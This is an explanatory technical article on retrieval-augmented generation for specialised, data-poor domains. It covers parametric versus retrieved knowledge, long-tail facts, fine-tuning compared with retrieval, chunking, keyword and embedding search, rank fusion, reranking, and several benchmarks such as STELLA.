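# Retrieval-augmented generation in specialised domains with little data: when retrieved text helps a language model and when it conflicts with what the model learned

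## What retrieval adds to a language model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method of answering questions with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The system first searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, the text that the model continues. Organisations use RAG mostly for subjects that a general model has learned little about, such as one company's machine manuals or one regulator's filings. They hope it will make answers more accurate and easier to check. Whether and how much it does so depends on what the model could already state, what the search finds, and what the model does when the two disagree.

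### Parametric knowledge

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Each prediction leads to a small adjustment of the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. Facts that occur often enough in the text become stored in the weights, so the trained model can state them without being given a document. This stored knowledge is called parametric knowledge, or parametric memory, because weights are also known as parameters.

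In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) showed that a language model had stored two Ernest Hemingway titles in its weights. In a task about Hemingway, they gave the model the opening "The Sun" without any documents, and it completed the title *The Sun Also Rises*. When they extended the text to end with "A", it completed *A Farewell to Arms*.

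The knowledge stored in a model's weights stops growing when training ends, and it never included a client's private files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, a survey by Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), describes two further problems that matter more for technical work: models tend to invent facts they lack, and they cannot identify the passage a known fact came from. Further training can add knowledge, but it requires access to the weights, costs more as the data grow, and can damage abilities the model already had. For these reasons, Tang and colleagues regard RAG as the default remedy.

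### One question through a basic system

A worker in factory safety training might ask what happens if a collaborative robot, an industrial arm that shares its workspace with people, takes 1,000 milliseconds to stop when its safety settings limit stopping time to 200 milliseconds. *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* (Hamilton, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives this question as an example. The answer has to combine the definition of the limit, the robot's stopping behaviour and the way the control system interprets the two, because no single line of the manual contains it.

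Before anyone asks a question, the system extracts the text of each document and cuts it into chunks. A separate model, the embedding model, converts each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings receive similar vectors. The system stores these vectors in an index. *From Naïve RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (de Costa, Anwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity producer, runs over its filings with the provincial energy regulator. The first version used chunks of 500 to 800 tokens, each labelled with its exhibit and year. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (Sunil, V and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole retrieval-augmented generation procedure, including these steps, as an algorithm.

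The embedding model also converts the worker's question into a vector. The retriever ranks the chunks by how close their vectors are to the question's, often in combination with a keyword search. In the Ontario Power Generation system, a slower, more accurate model called a reranker then compares the question with each of the top chunks and reorders them. The best chunks go into the prompt. In that system they totalled between 15,000 and 25,000 tokens, or roughly 20 to 50 chunks at that chunk size.

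The finished prompt contains instructions, the passages with their identifiers, and the question. The instructions typically tell the model to answer from the passages and to put the right identifier after each statement, so that the worker can look up the passage. The model continues this text as it would any other. Retrieval does not change its weights, and nothing in the basic design forces it to use the passages. The model also generates the citations, so an answer can be correct even when the passages it cites do not support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) points out.

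Such a system can fail on the robot question in several ways. A chunk boundary may separate the limit from the paragraph that explains its consequences. The retriever may find the chapter on safety limits but miss the one on the control system. Even if both reach the prompt, the model may combine them wrongly. De Costa and colleagues found the basic design rigid mainly because it searches only once, so the model cannot search again if the first search misses. The engineers could only fetch more chunks, which cost more and added irrelevant text.

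### Where the method came from

Lewis and colleagues, who worked at Facebook AI Research, University College London and New York University, introduced the term in 2020. Earlier systems had already searched documents for answers, but most of them copied a span of text out of a passage. The new system wrote its answers. It joined BART, a text generator with 400 million parameters, to an index of Wikipedia as it stood in December 2018, in 21 million chunks of 100 words each. In the simpler of its two versions, the probability of an answer y to a question x is approximately

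p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over the top-ranked passages z, usually five or ten in training. The first factor comes from the retriever and measures how relevant the passage is to the question. The second comes from the generator and gives the probability of the answer once that passage stands beside the question. An answer scores well if relevant passages make it likely. Lewis and colleagues trained the generator and the question half of the retriever together, from questions and answers alone, without telling the system which passage it ought to have found. Most present-day systems skip this joint training. They take a finished model and put all the passages into one prompt.

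The early results were good but uneven. On Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into Google, the system gave exactly the reference answer 44.5% of the time. The best closed-book model, which answers without retrieved passages, reached 36.6%, although it had 11 billion parameters. On one version of TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the scores were 68.0% and 60.5%. On WebQuestions they were 45.5% and 44.7%, so retrieval gave almost no advantage over the larger model.

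In another experiment, they listed 82 political offices whose holder had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the same model questions such as "Who is the President of Peru?" using a Wikipedia index from each date. With the 2016 index it named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, but only 4% of the 2018 leaders. With the 2018 index it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. Replacing the index was enough to update the answers, with no further training.

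### Long prompts and repeated search

In 2020 a model could take in only a few pages at a time, so a system had to select which text to include. Some models now accept a million tokens or more, and a small technical collection often fits into the prompt whole. Hamilton and colleagues compared this approach with retrieval on 162 questions about a manual mill, a computer-controlled lathe and a collaborative robot. They used two small OpenAI models, and a larger one graded the answers against an expert-validated key. With all three manuals in every prompt, 73.1% of answers were correct, compared with 65.4% with retrieval by meaning, but the longer prompts used 26 times as many tokens per question.

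That gap is 25 answers out of 324, a real but expensive advantage for safety training. More than a quarter of the answers were wrong even with every page of the manuals in the prompt. Some of those questions may have needed regulations that the original benchmark drew on and this experiment left out. Still, a model can evidently fail to use a passage that is in its prompt. Other comparisons have had different results, and *Is Progressive Disclosure All You Need for Long-Context Agents?* (2026) describes the recent literature on long prompts and retrieval as contradictory.

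The other variant, called agentic RAG, lets the model search repeatedly. The model issues a query, reads the results, and then searches again, opens a whole document or answers. Tang and colleagues define agentic RAG by the model's control over the search while it runs, so a fixed program that searches three times does not qualify. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trace the change to the weakness that de Costa and colleagues met in Ontario, which is that a single search happens before any reasoning and so cannot use what the reasoning turns up. The Ontario system has since become agentic too. Its model now fetches about five chunks at a time and opens a full document when the likely gain in evidence outweighs the delay and cost. It typically takes 10 to 20 minutes to answer a complex question.

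*AgenticRAG* (Suresh, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reports a large gain from repeated search. The Microsoft team tested its own system on FinanceBench, a set of 150 questions about long company filings. The system answered 92% correctly, compared with 24% for traditional RAG. A model given the right pages directly reached 94%, so search was no longer the main source of error. Each question used about 115,000 tokens, 7.8 times as many as a single search.

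Repeated search partly makes up for a weak first search, so I would not read the gap between 24% and 92% as its general value. In the same team's results on another benchmark, a single search with Microsoft's search engine ranked the right document first in 8% of cases, and repeated search with the same engine did so in 50%. A better retriever, used only once, reached 28%.

### Three meanings of "small sample"

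Researchers in specialised fields often describe their problem as small samples or scarce data. These terms cover three different shortages, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

RAG most directly addresses a shortage of training data on a subject, which can occur even when documents on that subject are plentiful. The Ontario filings run to thousands of pages, but they are proprietary, so a general model will have been trained on little of their content and will have little parametric knowledge of it.

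Developers may instead have too little material to build the system with, either few documents to search or few questions with known answers. A small collection of documents is not always a handicap. *Derivation Prompting* (2026) used fewer than a hundred chunks, so the system could run a slow, accurate reranker over all of them, which gave better results than embeddings alone. The developers also tried putting all the documents into the prompt. Having few labelled questions is a harder problem. A developer with 30 test questions can barely train anything on them, and if the system answers 24 correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%.

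Finally, there may be few measured cases to predict from. An engineer with records of eight bearing failures who wants to estimate when the next will occur has a small statistical sample. Retrieved text can help by supplying a relevant physical law or failure data from comparable machines. But the engineer still has only eight records for these bearings, and a fluent answer with citations may hide how little data the estimate rests on.

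### Incorrect and unsupported statements

Studies of RAG count two kinds of error, and often call both "hallucination". A statement is incorrect if it is false, whatever the passages contain. It is unsupported if the retrieved or cited passages do not back it, whether or not it is true. Many papers call a supported statement "faithful" or "grounded". In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge the two properties separately for more than 93,000 sentences from answers to search queries, and distinguished all four combinations. To illustrate these, suppose someone asks the question about Peru in December 2018, when the president is Martín Vizcarra. His predecessor, Pedro Pablo Kuczynski, resigned that March.

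| Combination | Passage in the prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| True and supported | A 2018 article with Vizcarra as president | Vizcarra |
| True but unsupported | An article on Peru's electoral system, without names | Vizcarra |
| False but supported | A 2016 article with Kuczynski as president | Kuczynski |
| False and unsupported | A 2018 article with Vizcarra as president | Keiko Fujimori |

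Systems that use retrieval sometimes give true answers that the retrieved text does not support. When none of the retrieved passages contained the answer to a question from Natural Questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues still answered correctly 11.8% of the time, from memory or by inference from clues. Such an answer is useful, but the reader cannot check it against the source. A false but supported answer is perhaps more dangerous in technical work, because checking the source does not reveal the error. Outdated sources can support such answers even though they were accurate when written, as with the 2016 article or a superseded maintenance manual left in the collection.

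Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* that a source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it, so a true elaboration missing from the source counts as an error if the criterion is lack of support, but not if it is contradiction. A loose resemblance to the source is not enough to make a claim supported. Ma and colleagues give the example of a document that dates the publication of the novel *1984* to 1949, and an answer that Orwell wrote it in 1949. They give 1948 as the year of writing and treat the mistake as relying too heavily on an accurate but misleading document. On a strict reading, the document never supported the answer, because it concerned only publication.

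Both labels apply to single statements, but an answer usually contains several. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of question answering inside companies, notes that a response can include the expected answer and also make unsupported claims. A response can also be entirely faithful and still fail, for instance by saying that the evidence is missing when the question could be answered.

Reducing unsupported statements can increase factual errors, and vice versa. If developers restrict the model to the retrieved passages, it makes fewer unsupported statements but repeats mistakes in the collection. If they let it depart from a passage based on its training, it may correct an outdated figure, but without a source for the correction. A fall in one error rate is therefore weak evidence that the answers have improved overall. When does adding passages lower both rates?

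## Why models know little about rare subjects, and whether to train or retrieve

Retrieval can help most where a model has little parametric knowledge. How much a model knows about a subject depends heavily on how often the subject appeared in its training text. Researchers call facts that rarely appear there long-tail facts, after the long row of short bars in a chart of facts sorted by frequency. Most facts in a maintenance manual are long-tail facts, if the training text included the manual at all.

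### Recall rises with the number of documents

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and counted the training documents that mention both a question's subject and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the TriviaQA questions correctly when there were about 10 such documents, and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The count is rough, since in a sample of 300 matched documents that the team read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

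People who could read the background text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that these questions are not inherently harder. The team also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had hardly learned those answers either. Mallen, Asai and colleagues, working at the same time, measured a subject's popularity by its Wikipedia page views instead of counting documents, and found a similar pattern. Their test set, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions.

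Collecting more web text may not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five training collections and found that the same facts were common or rare in all of them, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Larger models recall more, but recall improves slowly with size. The team extended the trend from the BLOOM models and estimated that a model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. That is over five million times the size of the largest BLOOM model, which is too far to extrapolate for the estimate to be taken literally. Better training text or methods could also change the trend.

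### What happens to a rare fact

A fact's expected effect on a model's weights during training is proportional to how often it appears in the training data, as Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in their review *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*. A rare fact has a weak, irregular effect, and later updates from more common material can overwrite it.

Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues at Apple found a way to reduce this overwriting (*Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, 2026). They asked models for the atomic numbers of the chemical elements, sorted into five groups by how often each element appears in training text. An ordinary model with 1.4 billion parameters got only 17% of the rarest group right. The team then added blocks of parameters, each reserved for one cluster of similar documents, so that text on other subjects could not change them. The blocks used for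 any one question added only about 10% to the model's size, yet accuracy on the rarest group rose to 83%. This supports the overwriting explanation, although all the blocks together also gave the model far more room for facts than the 10% suggests.

A model that lacks a fact can still produce a plausible answer, because its training rewards likely text. Badhe and colleagues give the example of a person born in eighteenth-century France, whom a model may describe as a peasant because that is a likely continuation. Even when the weights hold the right answer, common text-generation settings may exclude it by discarding low-probability tokens. Later training on human ratings can teach a model to decline obscure questions, but it can also suppress rare details that the model had learned.

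According to the same review, models may do well on standardised bar exam questions and still often give false answers about local statutes or the procedural rules of lower courts. A high score on a professional exam is therefore weak evidence that a model knows the rules of a particular jurisdiction.

### How far retrieval can replace memory

Kandpal and colleagues also tested models with oracle retrieval, meaning the prompt always contained a passage with the answer. Accuracy rose most on rare facts, and the models then did better on these than on common ones, as people had. When the prompt instead contained three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search, accuracy rose at every level of frequency, again most for rare facts.

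Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, asked how this benefit changes as a model learns more. They trained models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens of web text. They then let each model search collections of different sizes, drawn from the same source, and tested it on nine sets of questions. They summarised the results in a formula:

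L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − C·n^(−δ)·s^(−ζ)·log(1 + η·r)

L is the loss on the correct answer, which is lower when the model gives that answer a higher probability. The model has n billion parameters and was trained on d billion tokens, and the searchable collection contains r billion tokens. The variable s is the number of training tokens per parameter, divided by ten.

The first three terms describe a model without retrieval. Its loss falls towards a floor L₀ as the model and its training text grow, at rates set by A, α, B and β. The last term is the improvement from retrieval. C sets its size, and η sets how it changes as the collection grows. A positive δ means smaller models gain more, and a positive ζ means models with less training text per parameter gain more.

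Both exponents were positive on seven of the nine question sets. On Natural Questions, δ was about 0.6, so by the formula a 30-million-parameter model improves roughly 16 times as much as a 3-billion-parameter one, if both have the same collection and the same training text per parameter. When the team held out whole models' retrieval results and predicted them from the rest, the average error was about 6%.

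Most of the improvement came from fairly small collections. At one token of searchable text per model parameter, the median improvement was 91% of the largest one observed. For a model with a billion parameters, that means a billion tokens, and enlarging the collection to 20 billion added little. This result is little help in estimating how many manuals a company needs, because the collections were random samples of web text and the questions were general, whereas a question about one machine may depend on a single page.

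Retrieval also helped with text that the models had already trained on. For models from 728 million to 3 billion parameters, searching their own training text gave 72–92% of the improvement that searching new text gave. Evidently, a model can't always recall a document it trained on. An engineering team therefore has reason to index a public standard even if the model probably saw it in training.

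The results change when the measure is accuracy. On six multiple-choice sets, Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to the share of wrong choices, and on all six the larger and more heavily trained models gained more. Both results can hold. Suppose a passage raises a small model's probability for the correct option from 0.1% to 1%, and its probability for the best wrong option from 2% to 4%. The correct option is now ten times as likely, but the model still chooses the wrong one. In a larger model, the correct option might rise from 30% to 40% while the best wrong option falls from 35% to 25%. The correct option's probability grows by only a third, but the model now chooses it.

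Users see the answer but not the probability the model assigned to it, so accuracy is the better guide to whether retrieval is worthwhile. A more capable model can gain more accuracy from the same passages. However, the largest model in the experiment had only 3 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the trend continues in today's leading models.

### Writing a collection into the weights

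Developers can instead train an existing model further on their own documents. In continued pretraining, the model predicts the next token of the documents, as it did in its original training. In supervised fine-tuning, it trains on questions paired with answers. Both methods are meant to store the facts in the model's weights, unlike training that teaches a model to make better use of retrieved passages.

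Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) compared both methods with retrieval in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on questions about events of 2024, which happened after the models' original training. Each question had four options, so guessing would give 25%.

| Method | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
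| No new information | 28–33% |
| Continued pretraining | 32–39% |
| Retrieval | 65–75% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 81–88% |

When Yang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with retrieval, fine-tuning had an advantage that few small projects could reproduce. Two other language models had written questions from the same short passages, and the team trained on one model's questions and tested on the other's. The fine-tuned models had therefore practised on the tested facts in the test's format, and they had an output layer built for choosing among options. The retrieval system had only three worked examples in its prompt. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of fine-tuning can mix learning facts with learning the form of a test.

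Porwal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, on questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The model answered about 80% of the test questions correctly, but these closely resembled its training questions. The team then checked 39 function and parameter names in several steps, dropping any name that failed a step.

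The fine-tuned model could describe 20 of the 23 items with self-explanatory names, such as "cancel_job", but only 3 of the other 16. When the team described a task and asked for the matching function, the model gave the right name for 9 of the 20 and none of the 3. When it had to pick the right name from a list of similar ones, it was correct for only 1 of those 9. Its success at describing the items seems to have come mostly from inferring their meaning from their names.

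In 2023, John Schulman and, separately, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues raised the concern that fine-tuning a model on facts it does not know may teach it to guess. Porwal and colleagues followed this up with an experiment that counted any incorrect answer as a hallucination, judged against reference answers that language models had partly written. Their results are consistent with the concern but cannot confirm it, because they did not ask the model the same questions before fine-tuning. They also did not measure how well retrieval would have done.

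The wording of the training text matters too. In one experiment in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on 30 facts for 20 passes. It recalled all of them when the prompt used the original wording, but only half when the prompt was reworded. With the facts in the prompt and no training, recall was 83%.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, found that word order could have a similar effect. Their training sentences named each drug before the condition it treats, and the trained models correctly named the drug for a given condition in only 4–8% of cases. The team then added one sentence per drug in the opposite order. After this change, models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters correctly answered both this question and one about the drug's active ingredient for all 73 conditions. A model with 8 billion parameters did so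 for 67 conditions, and four other models did so for only 2 to 7.

A common remedy is synthetic training text, which restates each fact in several ways. In a test with 10,000 invented facts, Liu and colleagues raised recall from about 22% to 31% by using four wordings, without increasing the total number of repetitions. With four times as many repetitions, recall reached 92%. Retrieval doesn't need this rewriting, because the developer only has to index the original document.

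### Obscure facts in an index or in the weights

Liu and colleagues also compared retrieval with their own training method on 2,000 of the most obscure facts in PopQA. They wrote three short sentences for each fact. One version of the model trained on these sentences, while the retrieval systems searched for them among 200,000 unrelated Wikipedia paragraphs. In the clean index, each sentence was a separate entry. In the chunked index, the team placed each sentence in the middle of one of the unrelated paragraphs, to imitate a store of documents cut into chunks. The results for a 4-billion-parameter model were as follows:

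| Source of the fact | Clean index | Chunked index |
|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Trained into the weights | 89.8% | 89.8% |
| Keyword search, five passages | 98.3% | 74.9% |
| Search by meaning, five passages | 98.9% | 41.6% |
| Oracle retrieval | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Weights and keyword search together | 99.0% | 92.1% |

Retrieval did better than training with the clean index but worse with the chunked one. The oracle results show that the model could read the chunked passages well, so the problem was finding them. Keyword search included the answer in its five passages for 80% of the questions, while search by meaning did so for only 49%. When only one sentence in a paragraph is relevant, the paragraph's embedding mostly reflects its main subject instead of that sentence.

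Real manuals are usually easier to retrieve from, since the sentences around a fact tend to concern the same machine or procedure. The experiment therefore probably overstates the loss for a well-organised manual, but its estimate may be more accurate for meeting minutes or email threads. The experiment also favoured training, because the training text consisted of short, plain statements of the facts being tested.

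Training also had drawbacks that this comparison does not include. Training the same model on a different set of 291 facts lowered its score by 6.1 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, although its score on school science questions rose slightly. A smaller model that learned four batches of 500 invented facts in turn forgot many of the earlier ones, and its recall of the first batch fell from 51% to 16%. Mixing earlier material into each new round greatly reduced such losses, but developers then have to keep that material and train on it again.

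With retrieval, you can correct a fact by replacing a document, and readers can check the source. This favours retrieval for most technical collections, which change and need traceable answers. Training makes more sense for a small, stable set of facts that people ask about constantly. In the PopQA test, a question took about 75 tokens with the trained model and about 830 with keyword search over the chunked index.

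## Finding the right passage in a small technical collection

In the PopQA experiment with a chunked index, the model could use the right passage well, but search by meaning often failed to find it. A small collection makes slower, more accurate search methods practical, but it may contain each answer only once, so missing one passage can leave the model with nothing useful.

### Measuring a search

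Suppose three passages in a manual are relevant to a question, and the retriever returns 20 passages that include all three. Recall at k is the share of all relevant passages that appear in the top k results, so recall at 20 is 100%. Precision at k is the share of the top k results that are relevant. Here it is 3 out of 20, or 15%, and the other 17 passages in the prompt are irrelevant. If the retriever returned only five passages, two of them relevant, precision would rise to 40% but recall would fall to 67%.

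Neither measure accounts for repetition. An answer may need a limit, its exception and a definition. Five passages that all state the limit have a precision of 100% but contain only one of the three required facts. Coverage of required facts is the share of those facts that appear in the retrieved passages. *DCD* (Kovalskii, Belov and colleagues, 2026) uses a coarser version, which scores the retrieved text 0, 1 or 2 if it contains none, some or all of the reference information.

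*Domain-specific Information Retrieval* (Verberne, Piroi and Hanbury, 2026) cites surveys in which patent and medical searchers put recall first, while legal and recruitment searchers put precision first. In RAG, higher recall does not always improve the answers. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) tested two search agents (models that run their own searches) after giving them a wrong suggested answer. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised recall by 8.6 percentage points but changed accuracy by 0.5 points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 6.0).

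### Splitting documents

Chunking can separate text that only makes sense together. One chunk may end with "Restart the pump after ten minutes" and the next begin with "unless the high-temperature alarm is active". The lower half of a table may lose its header row, leaving a chunk with the number 85 but not its unit. A definition on page 3 rarely shares a chunk with the procedure on page 60 that relies on it.

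Many systems repeat the end of each chunk at the start of the next. Kovalskii and colleagues use an overlap of 5%, or 10% for repetitive documents. Overlap can keep an exception near a chunk boundary together with the rule it modifies, but it can't supply a definition from a distant part of the text. Another method, which they trace to the AI company Anthropic, uses a language model to add a short note to each chunk describing its place in the collection.

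*Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (Taiwo and Yusoff, 2026) compares four ways of splitting 60 documents from Nigeria LNG, a gas company. Fixed-size chunking cuts after a set number of characters. Recursive chunking tries paragraph breaks first, then line breaks, then spaces. Semantic chunking cuts where the embeddings of neighbouring sentences differ sharply, and structure-aware chunking cuts at headings. The team tested retrieval with 60 questions, and people judged the relevance of the results.

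| Method | Chunks | Mean reciprocal rank | F1 at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size | 4,014 | 0.575 | 0.183 |
| Recursive | 2,637 | 0.589 | 0.184 |
| Semantic | 10,685 | 0.557 | 0.167 |
| Structure-aware | 911 | 0.644 | 0.152 |

Reciprocal rank is 1 if the first relevant chunk is ranked first, 1/2 if it is ranked second, and so on. F1 combines precision and recall. Cutting at headings had the highest mean reciprocal rank but the lowest F1. Its chunks were much longer than the others, so the experiment does not separate the effect of headings from that of length. All four methods failed on piping and instrumentation diagrams, which contain little running text, with a best mean reciprocal rank of 0.106.

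### Keyword search

BM25, the standard keyword method, scores each chunk by the query words it contains. *Citation-Grounded Code Comprehension* (2025) gives the score of a chunk d for a query q as

BM25(d, q) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, d) · (k₁ + 1) / [f(t, d) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · |d| / avgdl)]

The sum runs over the words t in the query. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in chunk d, |d| is the chunk's length, and avgdl is the average chunk length. The setting k₁ controls how much repeated occurrences add, and b controls the penalty for long chunks. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is higher for words that occur in fewer chunks. If 1,500 of 5,000 chunks contain "valve" and three contain the tag number "XV-2041", the tag number has about six times the weight of "valve" under a common definition of IDF.

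BM25 matches exact words, so it works well for part numbers, error codes and rare terms if they are written the same way in the question and the document. A worker who types "XV2041" may find nothing if the number is formatted differently in the manual. Synonyms cause the same problem. In a collection of program code, a search for "authentication logic" misses a function called "verify_credentials".

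### Embedding search

An embedding search can connect those two phrases because it compares meanings instead of words. But one vector represents a whole chunk, and a changed digit in a part number may barely affect it. *ExecRetrieval* (2026) tested this kind of confusion on a collection of program code that included four faulty variants of every correct function, each with a single change. When four leading embedding models ranked the wrong code first, it was one of these variants in 91.5–99.4% of cases. A manual with nearly identical procedures for two pump models may cause similar errors.

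Embedding models also handle measurements poorly. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, found that two popular models placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because the first two look more alike as text. Across 24 models, similarity scores ordered pairs of measurements correctly 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), 13 models averaged 54% on a retrieval test that depended on numerical details, where chance was also 50%.

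Some researchers suspect a more basic limit. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, considered a collection of n documents in which some query must be able to retrieve every possible set of k documents. If the similarity scores of wanted and unwanted documents must differ by at least 2γ, they proved that the vectors need at least

d ≥ ln C(n, k) / ln(1 + 1/γ)

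dimensions, where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For 1,000 documents, sets of 10 and γ = 0.1, the minimum is 23. Real models need more than the minimum, but many have 1,000 to 4,000 dimensions, so this limit is unlikely to matter much in a small collection.

Embedding models did badly on LIMIT, a set of simple questions, such as who likes apples, that each have two correct documents. In a version with only 46 documents, even the best embedding model found fewer than 60% of the correct ones in its top two results. A large language model that read all 46 at once answered all 1,000 questions correctly. BM25 came close to a perfect score on the full set, but replacing words in the small version with synonyms cut its score by 89%, compared with 39% for one of the embedding models.

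Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, trace most of the difficulty to how models embed the question. They kept the document vectors fixed and, for each question, calculated a query vector that would rank the right documents first. On nearly all of their 20 datasets, the calculated vectors reached at least 95% recall, while the models' own query vectors rarely exceeded 50%. This suggests that the document vectors are usually good enough and that the models embed questions poorly.

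Multi-vector models may avoid part of the problem. They store a vector for each token and match the question's tokens to them individually. After training on LIMIT questions, one such model had 99.8% recall on new ones, compared with 6.8% for a single-vector model. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that for some ranking tasks single vectors must grow exponentially in size, while multi-vector embeddings can stay far smaller.

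Comparisons between keyword and embedding search also depend on the set-up. In *Embeddings vs. Grep* (2026), a study of code search, embeddings no longer had a significant lead once BM25 could use its own best chunk size, which was ten times larger or a whole file. Embeddings can also beat BM25 on rare terms. In *Think Before You Link* (2026), which matched names in several languages to reference entries, some of the largest gains from embeddings over BM25 were on rare names.

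### Rank fusion and reranking

Because the two methods fail on different questions, many systems run both and merge the results. BM25 scores and vector similarities are on different scales, so reciprocal-rank fusion uses only the positions:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d)

The sum runs over the ranked lists. The constant k, often 60, is unrelated to the k in recall at k. A passage ranked 1st by one search and 8th by the other scores 1/61 + 1/68 = 0.0311, which is lower than the score of a passage ranked 3rd and 2nd, 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320.

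Favouring agreement in this way can hurt searches for part numbers. If the only passage with the right number comes first in the keyword list but is missing from the embedding list, it scores 1/61 = 0.0164, which is less than the 0.0182 for a passage that both searches rank 50th. Developers can reduce this risk by giving the keyword list more weight. *A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature* (2026) uses a weighted formula to combine BM25, which is precise on acronyms, with embeddings, which can match "charge-collection efficiency" to "collected-charge fraction".

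A reranker can then compare the pump model in the question with the one in each candidate passage, because it processes the question and passage together. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026) defines a reranker as a model that only reorders a fixed set of candidates, so it cannot recover a passage that the first search missed. If the collection is very small, the reranker can score every chunk, so no passage is missed before reranking.

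A ready-made reranker may add little in a specialised field. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026) tested one on 750 Greek questions from five specialist domains and found no significant improvement over leaving the results in their original order. The reranker helped on legal questions but made the results worse on another set. The same design improved the ranking after training on Greek material, and the ready-made version also helped in a larger evaluation. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), several recent rerankers did worse than older models. Developers should test their own questions with and without the reranker.

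### The STELLA aerospace benchmark

General-purpose retrievers learn mostly from everyday text and questions, so they may represent a field's terms and abbreviations poorly. In *STELLA*, Kim (2026) measured how much retrievers depend on the exact technical term. Kim split about 26,000 public NASA reports into 2.4 million passages of 100 tokens, compiled a dictionary of terms that are rare in general English, and selected 500 passages with at least five such terms each. For each selected passage, GPT-5 wrote one question that used the terms and one that described them instead, for example replacing "propellant" with "a chemical substance that is burned to propel a rocket".

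The score, nDCG at 10, depends on where the source passage appears in the results. With one correct passage per question, the score is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third and 0 for anything below tenth.

| Retriever | With the terms | With descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.773 | 0.545 |
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron | 0.841 | 0.735 |
| Arctic-Embed-2.0-L | 0.785 | 0.558 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.779 | 0.608 |
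| BGE-M3 | 0.764 | 0.492 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.751 | 0.568 |
| mGTE | 0.682 | 0.462 |
| mE5-instruct | 0.591 | 0.361 |

When the questions contained the terms, BM25 outscored four of the seven embedding models. Every retriever did worse when the questions described the terms instead, and BGE-M3's score fell even more than BM25's, so embedding models evidently rely on matching words too. Model size was a poor predictor of performance. Arctic-Embed, with 0.6 billion parameters, did about as well overall as SFR-Embedding, with 7 billion.

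STELLA probably makes keyword search look better than it would be with real users, because GPT-5 copied terms from the passage that the retriever had to find. The benchmark also leaves out tables, figures and questions that need several passages. Some of its 2.4 million passages may answer a question as well as the target passage does but count as wrong. A small company collection would have fewer such passages.

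### Improving search with few labelled questions

Developers with few real questions can have a language model write questions for each passage and train the retriever on the question-passage pairs. Kim cites 2023 work by Dai and colleagues, who trained retrievers this way from eight examples. The generated questions need checking. After GPT-5 had criticised and revised the questions it wrote, Kim's automated grading still gave them 3.99 out of 5 for whether they could be answered from the passage alone.

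Training can also fail to carry over to new questions. When Wikum and colleagues fine-tuned two embedding models on BRIGHT, a set of questions that require reasoning, recall averaged 96–98% on the training questions but only 15–25% on new ones. Developers should therefore keep some real questions for testing. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (2026) uses generated questions to search building data without training on them. Its system adds the generated questions to the index, compares the user's question with them, and returns the chunks that the matching questions came from.

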